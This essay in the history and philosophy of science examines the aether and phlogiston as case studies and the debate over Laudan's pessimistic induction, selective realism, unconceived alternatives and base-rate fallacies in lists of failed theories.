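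Lorentz had an argument for his assumption that bodies contract as they move through the aether, though it looks like a desperate rescue in hindsight. If the forces that hold molecules together also act through the aether, motion might alter them as it alters electric forces, and a solid body would then change shape. He had no independent evidence for this in 1895, but scientists had rescued theories with similar assumptions before. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. A physicist in the 1890s could not know whether Lorentz's assumption would also turn out to be right.

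### What a reasonable physicist could have believed

In 1880 a physicist could reasonably be almost certain that the aether existed. Physicists had abandoned the emission theory of light. Michael Faraday had suggested in 1846 that light might be a vibration in lines of force, with no aether, but only as a speculation and without mathematics. Kelvin told an audience in Philadelphia in 1884 that the reality of the aether was one thing physicists were sure of. But it would have been overconfident to be equally sure what the aether was made of or how it moved near the earth, because theorists disagreed about both.

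It is easy now to see that the weak step in the argument for the ether was assuming that all waves need a medium because the familiar ones do. A careful person in 1880 might have allowed some chance that light was an exception, but nobody had a worked-out theory of light without a medium.

In 1895 it was still reasonable to believe in the aether, and Heinrich Hertz had added some support for it in the late 1880s by producing Maxwell's electromagnetic waves in the laboratory. The historian John Norton notes that Einstein, aged sixteen, wrote an essay that summer proposing experiments on the state of the aether, apparently without doubting that it existed. But a reasonable physicist would have treated the contraction as a conjecture and worried about the repeated failure to detect the earth's motion through the aether. Henri Poincaré suggested in the same year that such motion might be impossible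 to detect.

By 1910 physicists could explain the results without the aether. Einstein had shown in 1905 that two postulates were enough: the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion, and so is the speed of light in empty space. He described the aether as superfluous. In 1907 Max Laue showed that Fresnel's coefficient follows from Einstein's rule for adding velocities (Weinstein 2012). Under that rule, light in moving water travels at (*c*/*n* + *v*)/(1 + *v*/*cn*), which for small *v* is almost exactly the speed Fresnel's formula gives.

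Lorentz's mature theory made the same predictions as Einstein's about all these experiments, so no test could decide between them. Walter Kaufmann's 1906 measurements of fast electrons appeared to contradict both theories, and Alfred Bucherer's 1908 measurements supported both. A physicist in 1910 could still reasonably believe in an undetectable aether, as Lorentz did for the rest of his life, but could no longer reasonably regard its existence as established. Einstein's theory made the same predictions with fewer assumptions, and over the following years most theorists came to prefer it.

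This history does not fit well with the usual moral about experts who cling to a theory until an experiment refutes it. The 1887 result left physicists without a satisfactory aether theory, but a rival theory without an aether did not appear for another 18 years. Physicists then changed their minds fairly quickly. Einstein gave inconsistent accounts of how much the 1887 experiment influenced him, and he once said that he learned of it only after 1905.

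Even careful historians have to choose a date from which to judge the evidence. *From Drag to Invariance* (Weinstein, 2025) describes Arago's test, Fizeau's measurement and the null results as "recalcitrant" experiments whose cumulative weight pushed Einstein towards relativity. That description suits the physics of 1905, but in 1870 Fizeau's measurement was one of the aether theory's best successes. Hindsight is harmless when a writer labels it, as Janssen does in *The drag coefficient from Fresnel to Laue*. He observes that the seventeenth-century law of refraction already had the symmetry that relativity requires, and immediately calls the observation "a-historical".

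The aether's supporters built many mechanical models of it during the century and later dropped them. A fuller history might dwell on those models and make the supporters look much less sensible.

### Two readings of phlogiston

Phlogiston is the other stock example of a foolish theory. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off this substance. In their account, wood released phlogiston and left ash, while a metal released it and became a powder called a calx, now called an oxide. Charcoal was rich in phlogiston, so heating a calx with charcoal turned it back into metal. From the 1770s, Antoine Lavoisier replaced this account with one in which burning things combine with oxygen.

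Yudkowsky uses phlogiston as an example of a fake explanation. On his reading, chemists used it to explain results they had already seen. When a flame went out in a closed jar, they said the air had become saturated with phlogiston, but they had not predicted that the flame would go out. He thinks hindsight bias hid from them that the theory could explain any result, because a theory fitted to a known fact feels as though it had predicted the fact. He adds that they were not trying to be fools.

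The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon and that Lavoisier's system had serious faults of its own. Lavoisier held that all acids contain oxygen, which is false of hydrochloric acid, and he explained the heat of a fire by caloric, a weightless fluid that, like phlogiston, does not exist. His theory also could not explain why metals resemble one another, whereas the phlogiston theory explained it by saying that they all contain phlogiston. Chang thinks that the two sides cared about different problems and judged theories by different standards.

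Phlogiston theory made testable predictions, despite the claim that it predicted nothing. In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley suspected that inflammable air, our hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, a calx heated in the gas should absorb it and become metal. When he heated a calx of lead in the gas, the gas disappeared and he obtained lead. In modern terms, the hydrogen had taken oxygen from the calx and formed water. Priestley missed the water because he had collected the gas over water. The theory also predicted, wrongly, that a metal should become lighter when it gives off phlogiston and turns to calx, but metals gain weight in this process.

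Yudkowsky's reading fits some of the responses to that failure better. A few chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, and different defenders came to mean different things by the word. The historian Geoffrey Blumenthal and the philosopher James Ladyman have argued against Chang that by the late 1780s the phlogiston theories had problems that gave chemists good reason to abandon them. The dispute is partly about dates. A chemist who believed in phlogiston in 1770 had a theory that connected burning, rusting and smelting and had no developed rival, while one who believed in it in 1795 had to explain away a great deal. Anyone who cites phlogiston as a warning should specify which period's chemists they mean.

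### Whether cases can teach general lessons

Historians' differing readings of the same episode raise the question of what anyone can learn from it. In *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2001) argued that philosophers face a dilemma when they use case studies. A philosopher who chooses a case because it illustrates a point may have shaped the history to fit the point. One who starts from the case cannot reach a general claim, since it is unreasonable to generalise from one case or even two or three. Pitt concluded that even very good case studies do no philosophical work.

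He doubted that careful attention to context would help, because every episode has many contexts. He listed sixteen for Galileo, including the Counter-Reformation, the politics of the Medici court and Galileo's struggle to support his family. The historian has to choose among them, and the choice affects the lesson.

The aether illustrates the first half of the dilemma. Karl Popper cited the contraction hypothesis as an example of an ad hoc rescue, which protects a theory from refutation without adding anything testable. Adolf Grünbaum replied in 1959 that the hypothesis was testable, and that an experiment published in 1932 had tested it using an interferometer with arms of unequal length. The same episode has therefore been used as an example of both bad method and an ordinary conjecture that failed.

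Fischhoff's essay adds a statistical reason for caution. Someone with a fixed set of events and enough possible causes can always find an explanation that fits, but it will probably fail on new cases. He compares such a theory to a suit tailored so closely to one man in one pose that it won't fit anyone else, or even the same man later. The abandonment of the aether theory has hundreds of possible causes, and a single case cannot show which of them mattered.

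Richard Burian (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, agreed that there is no single scientific method for a case to reveal, but rejected Pitt's conclusion. He defended case studies that begin with some general knowledge of an issue and do not try to test universal claims. A case can show, for example, how scientists from several disciplines correct one another's biases. This is useful, but it is much less than people want when they cite the aether as a reason to distrust experts in general.

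In *Narrative and evidence* (2015), Katherina Kinzel concluded that case studies can give philosophical claims some, but limited, support, because a case study is a constructed narrative and the historian's theoretical assumptions influence what counts as a fact in it. Fischhoff makes a related point that the more links a narrative has, the less likely it is that all of them are true.

One response is to study more cases. In *Scrutinizing Science* (1988), Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan collected philosophers' claims about how science changes, including those of Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, and restated them in a common vocabulary. Their contributors then tested the claims against episodes from the history of science. This improved on choosing one convenient example, since a claim could fail. But the contributors used episodes they had already studied, so the collection was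 not a random sample, and each contributor still had to interpret the history before testing anything against it.

Philosophers also keep returning to the same few cases, which are easy to cite because readers already know them. *The tragedy of the canon*, a 2021 paper by Agnes Bolinska and Joseph Martin, argues that these stock examples became standard haphazardly, often for reasons that had little to do with how well they suited the argument. For Bolinska and Martin, a case can serve as evidence for a philosopher's claim when the features relevant to that claim give a reasonably complete causal account of how the episode turned out. They call such a case canonical. By this test, the aether would be evidence of experts' overconfidence only if overconfidence explained a good part of why they were wrong, and the history above gives little reason to think it did.

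### Which features carry over

Even when we understand a past case well, we still have to decide which of its features to expect in new cases. *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, by the philosopher Guy Hetzroni, addresses this problem for successful theories. Physicists often defend a new theory by pointing out that its methods resemble those behind an old success, but any two theories resemble each other in countless ways. For example, if all past successful theories had been built in leap years, that would give us no reason to expect a theory built in 2028, another leap year, to succeed.

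Hetzroni calls a feature projectable if it can reasonably be carried forward. At a minimum, it must have contributed to the old theory's success with the evidence. He gives most weight to similarities in how scientists reasoned from evidence, and he doubts that shared mathematics is enough by itself. His example is symmetry arguments, which guided much of modern physics. Two physicists extended the same past success of these arguments to gravity and reached different theories. In 1956 Ryoyu Utiyama recovered Einstein's general relativity. In 1961 Tom Kibble used a slightly different version of the arguments and arrived at a theory with a different geometry of space and time.

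This approach reads the past in the light of present knowledge, and Hetzroni considers whether it is just another form of Whig history. He answers that a reconstruction must connect with ideas that actually influenced the episode. Otherwise, scientists would appear to have stumbled on good theories by bad reasoning, and we could learn nothing from them. He therefore regards detailed history as necessary for drawing lessons.

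His test applies to failures as well. Physicists in 1880 believed in an aether that nobody had observed, but many of them also believed in unobserved atoms and were right, so the lesson cannot be to reject whatever has not been observed. Nor can it be to distrust near-unanimity, since experts are also nearly unanimous about a great deal that is true. The assumption that light must resemble the familiar waves is more promising, because it contributed to the error. Anyone applying that lesson to a present theory would have to show that the theory depends on a similar extension from familiar cases to a new one. They would also need to know how often such extensions fail, which the aether alone cannot establish because it is only one instance.

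## The pessimistic induction and the replies to it

A long list of failed theories may seem to show how often science goes wrong, although a single failure cannot. Philosophers have argued for decades over one such list and over the pessimistic induction, the inference that present theories are probably false because past ones failed. The argument threatens scientific realism, the view that well-tested, successful theories are at least approximately true. Realists usually argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true, which is known as the no-miracles argument.

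### From Poincaré to Laudan

Poincaré gave one of the most memorable statements of the pessimistic induction, but he wanted to refute it. In 1900 he told a physics congress in Paris that laypeople see theories abandoned one after another, "ruins accumulated on ruins", and conclude that theories are worthless. He thought they had overlooked what survives. For example, Fresnel assumed that light was a motion of the aether when he worked out how much of it a surface reflects. Maxwell's theory described light differently but kept Fresnel's equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poincaré inferred that science can discover how things are related but not what they are in themselves.

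In 1978 Hilary Putnam put the worry in terms of reference. A scientific term refers if it names something that exists, so "atom" refers and "phlogiston" does not. Putnam reasoned that if no term from the science of fifty years ago referred, we should expect that no present term refers either. He called this result disastrous and tried to avoid it with a theory on which a word like "electricity" picks out whatever causes the effects that led people to introduce the word. Scientists who describe electricity differently can still be talking about the same thing.

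This makes it very easy for a term to refer. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested in 1982 that "aether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford replied that this defense is worthless to realists. If a term can refer while the theory is badly wrong about the thing it refers to, then successful reference gives us no reason to trust the theory.

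Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, supplied the historical evidence. He listed twelve theories that had been successful and whose central terms, by present standards, referred to nothing:

- the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy
- the humoral theory of medicine, which blamed illness on an imbalance of bodily fluids
- the effluvial theory of static electricity, which explained it by streams of fine matter
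- catastrophist geology, with its worldwide flood
- the phlogiston theory of chemistry
- the caloric theory, in which heat is a weightless fluid
- the vibratory theory of heat
- theories of a vital force in living things
- the electromagnetic aether
- the optical aether
- the theory of circular inertia, in which undisturbed motion follows a circle
- theories of spontaneous generation, in which living things arise from lifeless matter

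Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and covered a broad range of facts. He also argued that a successful theory can be false even when its terms refer, as with the geology of 1920 to 1960, which assumed that continents never move sideways. He gave examples of theories that were on the right track but failed for a long time, such as Wegener's, which was "strikingly unsuccessful" for some thirty years.

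Laudan added that for every successful past theory whose terms refer, one could probably find half a dozen whose terms do not. Later writers often repeat this six-to-one ratio, but he introduced it with "I daresay" and admitted that a proper test would need a much more extensive historical search. Any such ratio also depends on how one counts theories. His list has separate entries for the optical and electromagnetic aethers, which Maxwell had identified as the same medium, and for two rival theories of heat.

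### Two uses of the list

Laudan's list can support the forecast that most successful present theories will probably turn out false, because most successful past theories did. But the list is a bad sample for this inference. Laudan selected on the outcome by looking for successful theories that scientists had abandoned, so he could have found the same twelve whether 5% or 95% of successful theories had failed. His examples also come mostly from before the twentieth century. Peter Lewis and others have raised a further objection about probabilities, which the next section examines.

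Even with a fair sample, the forecast is also weak because it puts Einstein's theory of gravity and the humoral theory of medicine in one class and leaves out the evidence for each. If the historical failure rate settled how likely a theory is to be true, there would be no point in testing it.

Laudan's list can also serve as a set of counterexamples to the claim that success implies truth. How he chose his cases does not matter for this use, just as a black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white even if someone spent years looking for one. A single successful false theory would be enough, and it could be a current one.

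Most realists, however, claim only that success is a reliable sign of truth, not that it always implies truth, as the philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2015) points out in *Historical Inductions*. A few successful false theories do not refute realism, just as a few smokers who never get lung cancer do not refute the claim that smoking makes the disease more likely.

That answer protects the modest claim but not the no-miracles argument. A few non-smokers with lung cancer would refute the claim that only smoking could explain the disease. In the same way, if false theories have sometimes been very successful, something other than truth can produce success, and realists have to explain why it does not usually do so. The counterexamples therefore weaken the main argument for realism without showing that present theories are false.

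Mizrahi also objects that critics of realism have to trust present theories to call past ones false. Stanford avoids this by comparing successful theories of the same subject with one another. Physicists have successfully described light as particles, as waves in a material medium and as something that fits neither description. At most one of these three accounts is true, and we don't need to know which one to conclude that at most a third of them are. But to extend that figure to science as a whole, a critic has to show that theories changed as often in other fields, which again raises the problem of how to select cases.

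### Counting only mature theories with new predictions

Realists have tried to shorten Laudan's list. Stathis Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, argues that Laudan's standard of success is too low, because anyone can adjust a theory to fit facts already known. He requires novel predictions instead. A prediction can be novel because the phenomenon was unknown, as with Poisson's bright spot, or because nobody used the phenomenon to build the theory. Everyone knew about the tides, for example, but Newton did not use them to build the theory that explained them.

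Psillos also requires that a theory belong to a mature science, one whose researchers share well-established background beliefs. In his view, the study of heat became mature once researchers agreed that perpetual motion is impossible, that heat flows from warm bodies to cold ones, and that Newton's mechanics holds. This requirement excludes the humoral and effluvial theories, and he doubts that the crystalline spheres or circular inertia had any real predictive success.

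Laudan had answered the appeal to maturity in advance. Some realists defined a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, so mature theories survive by definition. Psillos's definition avoids this fault but still leaves much freedom in deciding when a field became mature. Laudan also objected that realists had set out to explain why science succeeds, and that immature sciences had succeeded too. In any case, nineteenth-century optics was part of mathematical physics, and Putnam himself had said that physics is mature if any science is.

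The demand for novel predictions is easier to defend, because we can check whether a theory meets it before knowing the theory's fate. But it doesn't remove every case. Psillos concedes that the caloric theory and the optical aether pass both tests. In 2013, Vickers published a list of twenty cases in which a theory that scientists later rejected had apparently made successful predictions. The list includes August Kekulé's theory of the benzene molecule and Niels Bohr's prediction of the light that ionised helium emits.

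### The parts that did the work

Psillos's main reply is that scientists rarely abandon every part of a theory. A theory contains many claims, and some of them contribute nothing to its successes. If later theories kept the claims that produced those successes, then success is still linked to truth. Philosophers call this position selective realism.

Psillos counts a hypothesis as essential to a theory's correct prediction if the theory's other hypotheses could not produce the prediction alone and no available substitute would have done as well. A substitute counts only if it has some independent support, since otherwise one could always write the predicted result into a new hypothesis.

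His main example is the caloric theory. Newton had calculated the speed of sound in air as √(*p*/*ρ*), where *p* is the pressure and *ρ* the density, which is about 15% too low because he assumed that the air's temperature stays constant. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who worked with the caloric theory, realised that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for the heat to escape, so the air warms and becomes harder to compress. The corrected formula is √(*γp*/*ρ*), where *γ* is about 1.4 for air. The calculation requires that compression warms the air but not that heat is a fluid, and physicists kept the formula after they abandoned the caloric theory.

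Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines fits less easily. In 1824 he showed that the most work an engine can get from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it operates. The result survives, and Psillos counts Carnot among the scientists who were suspicious of caloric. But Carnot's proof assumed that an engine passes on all the heat it receives, as a water wheel passes on water, which is false because some of the heat becomes work. Rudolf Clausius proved the result without this assumption in 1850, so the assumption was dispensable, but physicists took a quarter of a century to find a proof that didn't need it.

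Vickers has made the realist's task easier. On his account, when a critic names a false assumption that led to a success, the realist only has to find a weaker claim that the assumption implies and that is enough for the prediction. For example, "compression squeezes a fluid out of the air's particles and warms the air" implies "compression warms the air", and Laplace needed only the weaker claim. Vickers noticed the danger that one may be able to keep weakening the claim until only the mathematics remains. Some critics think his procedure fails on actual cases. Dana Tulodziecki argued in 2021 that it cannot deal with the successes of the nineteenth-century miasma theory, which attributed disease to bad air.

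### Telling the parts apart in advance

Stanford objects that realists identify which parts of an old theory produced its successes only after they know which parts survived. They use present science to decide which of the theory's claims were true, and again to decide which claims produced the successes, so the agreement between the two answers is not evidence for realism. This resembles hindsight bias, though here knowledge of the outcome makes past scientists look better than they were.

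Psillos had foreseen this objection. He argued that scientists make the distinction themselves, while a theory is still in use. Laplace, Lavoisier and Carnot believed some parts of the caloric theory and treated others as speculation, and the parts they believed tended to survive.

Stanford answers with three scientists who judged wrongly. Lavoisier wrote that it was difficult to conceive of the phenomena of heat without a real, material fluid. Maxwell insisted that energy must be in some substance while it travels between two bodies. In 1892 the biologist August Weismann argued that each cell of the body must receive a different portion of the hereditary material, because cells with identical material could not develop differently. He called this conclusion inevitable. Biologists now know that nearly all the cells of a body carry the same genes and differ in which ones are active. Stanford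 argues that if these scientists could not tell which parts of their theories were indispensable, we should not trust our judgement about ours.

In a later reply, Psillos used Einstein as an example. Newton's theory accounted for 531 arc-seconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, leaving about 43 unexplained. Einstein accepted the Newtonian part of the explanation and identified the law of attraction as its source. He therefore required his own theory to recover that law as an approximation. He could do this without using the new theory to decide what had worked in the old one.

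Scientists can sometimes identify in advance the parts of a theory responsible for its success, but Stanford's cases show that they sometimes fail. Neither side has shown how often they succeed. A method that works only some of the time is not much help in deciding which parts of a present theory to believe. Psillos claims that leading scientists were never committed to caloric, but Stanford cites Lavoisier, one of Psillos's own sources, for the opposite conclusion.

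### Sommerfeld's formula

The hardest case on Vickers's list comes from atomic physics. In 1913 Bohr had described the hydrogen atom as an electron circling a nucleus in one of a fixed set of orbits, with light given off when the electron drops from one orbit to another. Spectroscopes showed that some of hydrogen's spectral lines are really groups of lines very close together, which Bohr's circular orbits could not explain. Arnold Sommerfeld allowed the orbits to be ellipses and applied Einstein's relativity to the electron. Orbits of the same size but different shapes then have slightly different energies. To a close approximation, his formula of 1916 gives the energy as

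*E* = −(13.6 eV/*n*²) × [1 + (*α*²/*n*²)(*n*/*k* − 3/4)],

where *n* is a whole number that fixes the size of the orbit, *k* is a whole number that fixes its shape, and *α* is a constant of about 1/137. For *n* = 2, the two permitted shapes differ by about 0.000045 eV, or roughly one part in 75,000 of the total energy. Friedrich Paschen's measurements on ionised helium agreed with the theory.

Physicists gave up electron orbits in the mid-1920s and discovered that the electron has spin, which Sommerfeld had not included. In 1928 Paul Dirac's new theory of the electron, which had spin and no orbits, led to exactly the same formula for the energy levels as Sommerfeld's. Only the meaning of *k* had changed, since it now depended on the electron's total angular momentum, including spin.

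The prediction was precise, it came from a mature science, and Sommerfeld obtained it by calculating with orbits that do not exist. It matched because his omission of spin and his treatment of the electron as a particle on a path introduced errors that cancel for hydrogen. But a realist who accepts this explanation admits that a false theory can succeed by coincidence. Vickers argued in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (2020) that realists can still account for the case. The best candidate for a true part of Sommerfeld's theory that produced the prediction is the mathematical structure it shares with Dirac's theory, and nobody could have identified that structure before Dirac.

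How much this should trouble realists depends on how common such coincidences are. Physicists have made a great many successful predictions, so one or two lucky ones would be no surprise. The theory of orbits also had conspicuous failures, including wrong energies for ordinary helium, and by the early 1920s several leading physicists expected that it would have to be replaced. Its confirmed formula was good evidence, but they did not treat it as conclusive.

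### An induction over what survived

Sommerfeld's formula is still in use, although his account of the atom is not. Poincaré noticed this pattern, which suggests a more modest induction. When scientists replaced successful theories, they usually kept the equations and measured regularities that had worked, so present ones will probably survive too, even if present accounts of what the world contains do not. Pierre Duhem defended a similar position in 1906. He distinguished the part of a theory that represents experimental laws from the part that explains them, and argued that the representation largely carries over while the explanations are replaced.

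This induction withstands Stanford's objection better than Psillos's version does, because scientists can tell in advance which equations they have tested and over what range. But it gives up most of what realists wanted to defend. Someone who accepts only the retained regularities can expect engineers' calculations to remain reliable, but takes no position on whether electrons exist.

The record of retention isn't perfect either. Laudan argued that later theories sometimes fail to explain what earlier ones explained. For example, once chemists gave up phlogiston, they could no longer explain why metals resemble one another. Stanford adds that an equation can survive without remaining important. In the 1890s Francis Galton proposed that half of a person's inheritance comes from the two parents, a quarter from the four grandparents, an eighth from the eight great-grandparents, and so on. Modern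 genetics gives the same averages under certain conditions, but geneticists do not regard the series as a basic law of inheritance. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had noticed around 1900 that historical pessimism, if sound, threatens equations as well as explanations.

### Theories nobody had thought of

In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Stanford develops a separate argument that is about scientists more than theories. Scientists often accept a theory by eliminating its rivals, and this method is only as good as the set of rivals they consider. Weismann argued this way when he said that nothing but his own theory could explain how cells come to differ. Stanford claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of the time supported just as well, including the ones that later replaced their own. He calls this a new induction over the history of science,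 and concludes that present theories probably have similar unconceived alternatives.

His evidence is eight theoretical changes, in chemistry, embryology, heat, electricity and magnetism, disease, light, heredity and the origin of species. He gives heredity the most attention. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that all parts of the body send tiny particles to the reproductive cells. Galton and Weismann offered other theories, but none of the three arrived at the theory geneticists adopted after 1900.

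Mizrahi argues that Stanford and Vickers both chose cases that suited their conclusions. Vickers's list leaves out successful theories that nobody has rejected as false, and Stanford's leaves out successful theories that had no equally well-supported rival that was still unconceived. Mizrahi does not accuse them of doing this deliberately, since a biased sample misleads whether or not anyone intended it. He has also drawn random samples of theories, with more encouraging results, which a later section examines.

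He also disputes the cases. Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on inheritance in 1865, three years before Darwin published his hypothesis, so somebody had already conceived of the alternative. This objection seems weak to me, because Mendel's work was almost unknown until 1900 and Stanford is concerned with the rivals that a scientific community considers. Mizrahi makes the same objection about electricity, which Thomas Browne had described as a power to attract light bodies in 1646, and about species, which Greek and Roman writers had already imagined changing. These examples are weaker still, because neither Browne nor the ancient writers had a developed theory that the evidence supported.

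The charge of selection is stronger. Stanford's fields include much of the fundamental science of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so his sample is less arbitrary than a set of odd cases. But he chose them knowing that theories in those fields had been replaced. William Harvey's 1628 account of the circulation of the blood and the view that the earth orbits the sun are also part of the record, and no unconceived rival has displaced either. So Stanford has shown that scientists in several important fields failed to think of the right theory, but not how often such failures happen.

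### Whether we resemble our predecessors

Even a complete record of past errors would be evidence about present theories only if present scientists are similar to past ones in the relevant ways. Sherrilyn Roush argues in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction* (2010) that if our methods differ from our predecessors' in ways that affect reliability, their failures are evidence about their methods and not about ours.

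For centuries doctors believed that bloodletting cured many diseases, partly because they did not compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. Randomised trials were designed to correct that source of error. The failure of bloodletting therefore gives us little reason to doubt a drug that has passed several good trials, though it gives us more reason to doubt treatments that doctors still use without such trials.

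Roush's reply requires pessimists to identify what led past scientists astray and show that present scientists still do it. Realists have to show that new methods deal with that kind of error. Showing that methods have changed is not enough, because methods always change. Gerald Doppelt argues that the best present theories meet standards of evidence that no earlier theory could meet. Critics reply that earlier scientists could have said the same about their predecessors, and Brad Wray has made a similar point against Ludwig Fahrbach, who appeals to the growth of science. Scientists in 1890 and in 1950 could each have claimed that their theories were exempt from the historical pattern.

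A realist can reply that the claim was weaker in 1890 than it is now because the evidence was weaker, and this is surely right for some theories. But this reply is less effective against Stanford's new induction. Better instruments and larger experiments help scientists reject existing theories, but it is less obvious that they help anyone think of alternatives, so realists would need some evidence that scientists have become better at that too.

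### Truth and good judgement

Realists and their critics disagree about whether successful theories are true. That is a separate question from how well scientists judge evidence, and the pessimistic induction assumes that they judge it fairly well. Laudan listed only theories that he thought had explained a wide range of facts and made correct predictions. He recalled Maxwell's remark that the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Theories accepted on poor evidence would not have helped his argument, because realists never claimed that those were true. People who cite Laudan's list to show that experts judge badly are therefore misusing it. At most it shows that people can judge good evidence well and still accept a false theory.

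A scientist can also reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. Galileo was right that the earth moves, but he wrongly thought the tides proved it. A historian who judged him only by whether his conclusion was true would miss this mistake.

The pessimistic induction also doesn't favour people who reject the scientific consensus. If the history of science lowers the probability that an accepted theory is true, it also lowers the probability that their rival theory is true, and the rival usually has less evidence behind it.

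The argument from famous errors is most plausible for untested theories, and there the realism debate is of little use to either side. Every theory on Laudan's list had some empirical success, and the no-miracles argument starts from such success, so neither is much of a guide to a theory that has had none. Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives applies more directly. Experts who accept an untested theory because its rivals look worse rely heavily on having thought of the right rivals, and they have not yet had an experimental result that made them look for more.

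## Base rates and selected samples

Philosophers who disputed Laudan's list mostly argued about its cases, such as whether the caloric theory had ever been successful enough to count. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that this was unnecessary because Laudan's conclusion doesn't follow even if every case is sound. His objection is arithmetical and applies to any collection of famous errors.

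### Successful theories that were false

Lewis treats success as a test for truth, much as a doctor uses a blood test for a disease. The test is reliable if few false theories succeed (false positives) and few true ones fail (false negatives). Laudan's list shows that many successful theories were false, but not how often false theories succeed. To learn that, a historian would also have to count the unsuccessful false theories, which Laudan had no reason to list.

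An invented example shows how far apart the two proportions can be. Suppose scientists proposed 1,000 theories, of which 100 were true, and 95% of the true theories succeeded but only 5% of the false ones did. Then 95 true theories and 45 false ones succeeded. A critic could list 45 false theories that succeeded, almost four times as many as Laudan listed, even though success was a good test of truth. The table repeats the calculation with fewer and with more true theories.

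| True theories among the 1,000 | Successful and true | Successful and false | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The test is equally good in every row, and only the base rate differs. Philosophers in this debate usually state the base rate as the share of theories that are true, not the share that are wrong. Success multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 95/5, or 19, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 19 to 49. The length of the critic's list is a poor guide to which row we are in, because it falls by only about half from the top row to the bottom, while the share of successful theories that are false falls from 72% to 5%.

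According to Worrall's *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, Lewis used different figures: one theory in 25 is true, a fifth of false theories succeed, and a fifth of true theories fail. Successful false theories then outnumber successful true ones by six to one, which is the ratio Laudan guessed.

Worrall, who defends a form of realism himself, doubts that realists should take much comfort from this. If 24 theories in 25 are false, success must be very strong evidence of truth to make a successful theory probably true. Lewis answers that true theories were rare in the past and are common now. Worrall finds a change of that size fanciful in any mature science. Lewis's calculation shows that a realist could consistently believe in such a change, but gives no reason to think that it happened.

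Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, asks which theories belong in the count of false and unsuccessful ones. The count might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the journals. If we add 9,100 forgotten false proposals to the middle row of the table, the share of false theories that succeed drops from 5% to 0.45%, and success looks like an excellent test of truth. But the same 140 theories succeeded, and 45 of them are false. Someone deciding whether to believe a successful theory needs to know how many of those 140 are false. Lewis is right that the list does not discredit the test, but that doesn't settle whether to believe a successful theory.

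### Fields that change their minds often

A list of discarded theories can also mislead because some fields discard theories much faster than others. The philosopher Marc Lange raised this objection in 2002, and Saatsi explains it with a company board of ten directors that has changed 240 times in ten years. All the changes may have been in one seat while the other nine directors stayed throughout, so a new director who expects most of the board to be gone within a year could be wrong.

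Suppose that over a century, ten fields of science each hold one theory at a time. Nine of them each keep one true theory throughout, while the tenth adopts a new theory every decade. Scientists have then held 19 theories and discarded nine, or 47%, yet at any moment at most one accepted theory in ten was false. If the tenth field changed its theory every year, the discarded share would rise to 99 of 109, or 91%, but still at most one accepted theory in ten would be false at any moment.

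Lange concludes that pessimists about present theories need a stronger premise than the usual one, that most theories ever accepted were false. They have to show that most of the theories accepted at a typical past moment were false. Laudan's list draws heavily on a few subjects whose theories changed often, since two theories of heat and two aether theories make up a third of it.

Saatsi agrees that Lange has found a flaw in forecasts about which theories scientists will replace, but thinks it doesn't affect Laudan's argument that success does not show truth, which needs no such forecast. On Saatsi's view, if success is the only evidence for the nine stable theories, they belong in the same pool as the discarded ones. He thinks their longevity counts in their favor only if realists can show that truth best explains it, and in 2005 he knew of no argument that did so.

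This seems too strict for theories that scientists keep testing. A theory that has survived a century of attempts to refute it has evidence that a ten-year-old theory lacks. But if nobody can test a theory, its long life may show only that nobody has found a way to challenge it.

Lange's point also gives little reason for confidence in a new theory. In the example, once the first decade is over, every theory less than ten years old belongs to the field that keeps replacing its theories. That field's record is a better guide to a recent theory than the record of science as a whole. According to *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, a pessimistic argument about medicine alone avoids some of the problems of the general argument, although such local arguments do not add up to a pessimistic view of all science.

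### Features that failures share

Thaler hoped that a collection of wrong beliefs would reveal what makes such mistakes more likely. The collection alone can't show this, because a trait common among failed theories may be just as common among theories that held up. Suppose that 16 of 20 failed theories were mathematically elegant, and so were 160 of 200 theories that held up. Then 16 of 176 elegant theories failed, as did 4 of 44 inelegant ones. Both rates are about 9%, so the elegant theories were no more likely to fail.

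The same 20 failures could support two other lessons. If 100 of the 200 successes were elegant, 14% of elegant theories and 4% of inelegant ones would have failed, making elegance a warning sign. If 190 of the successes were elegant, 8% of elegant theories and 29% of inelegant ones would have failed, making elegance a good sign. The failures are identical in all three cases, so we can't learn which lesson is right by studying them more closely.

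Selection on the outcome causes the same trouble in other fields. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how it had misled researchers studying economic development. Several fast-growing countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had kept their trade unions weak, which suggested that controlling labour helps growth. When she looked at a wider range of developing countries, she found little sign of the link.

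Some claims can be tested on a sample of failed theories alone. A single counterexample would refute Vickers's view that scientists have never overturned a 95% consensus, so failed theories are the right place to look for one. Testing claims about what makes failure more or less likely always requires successful theories as well.

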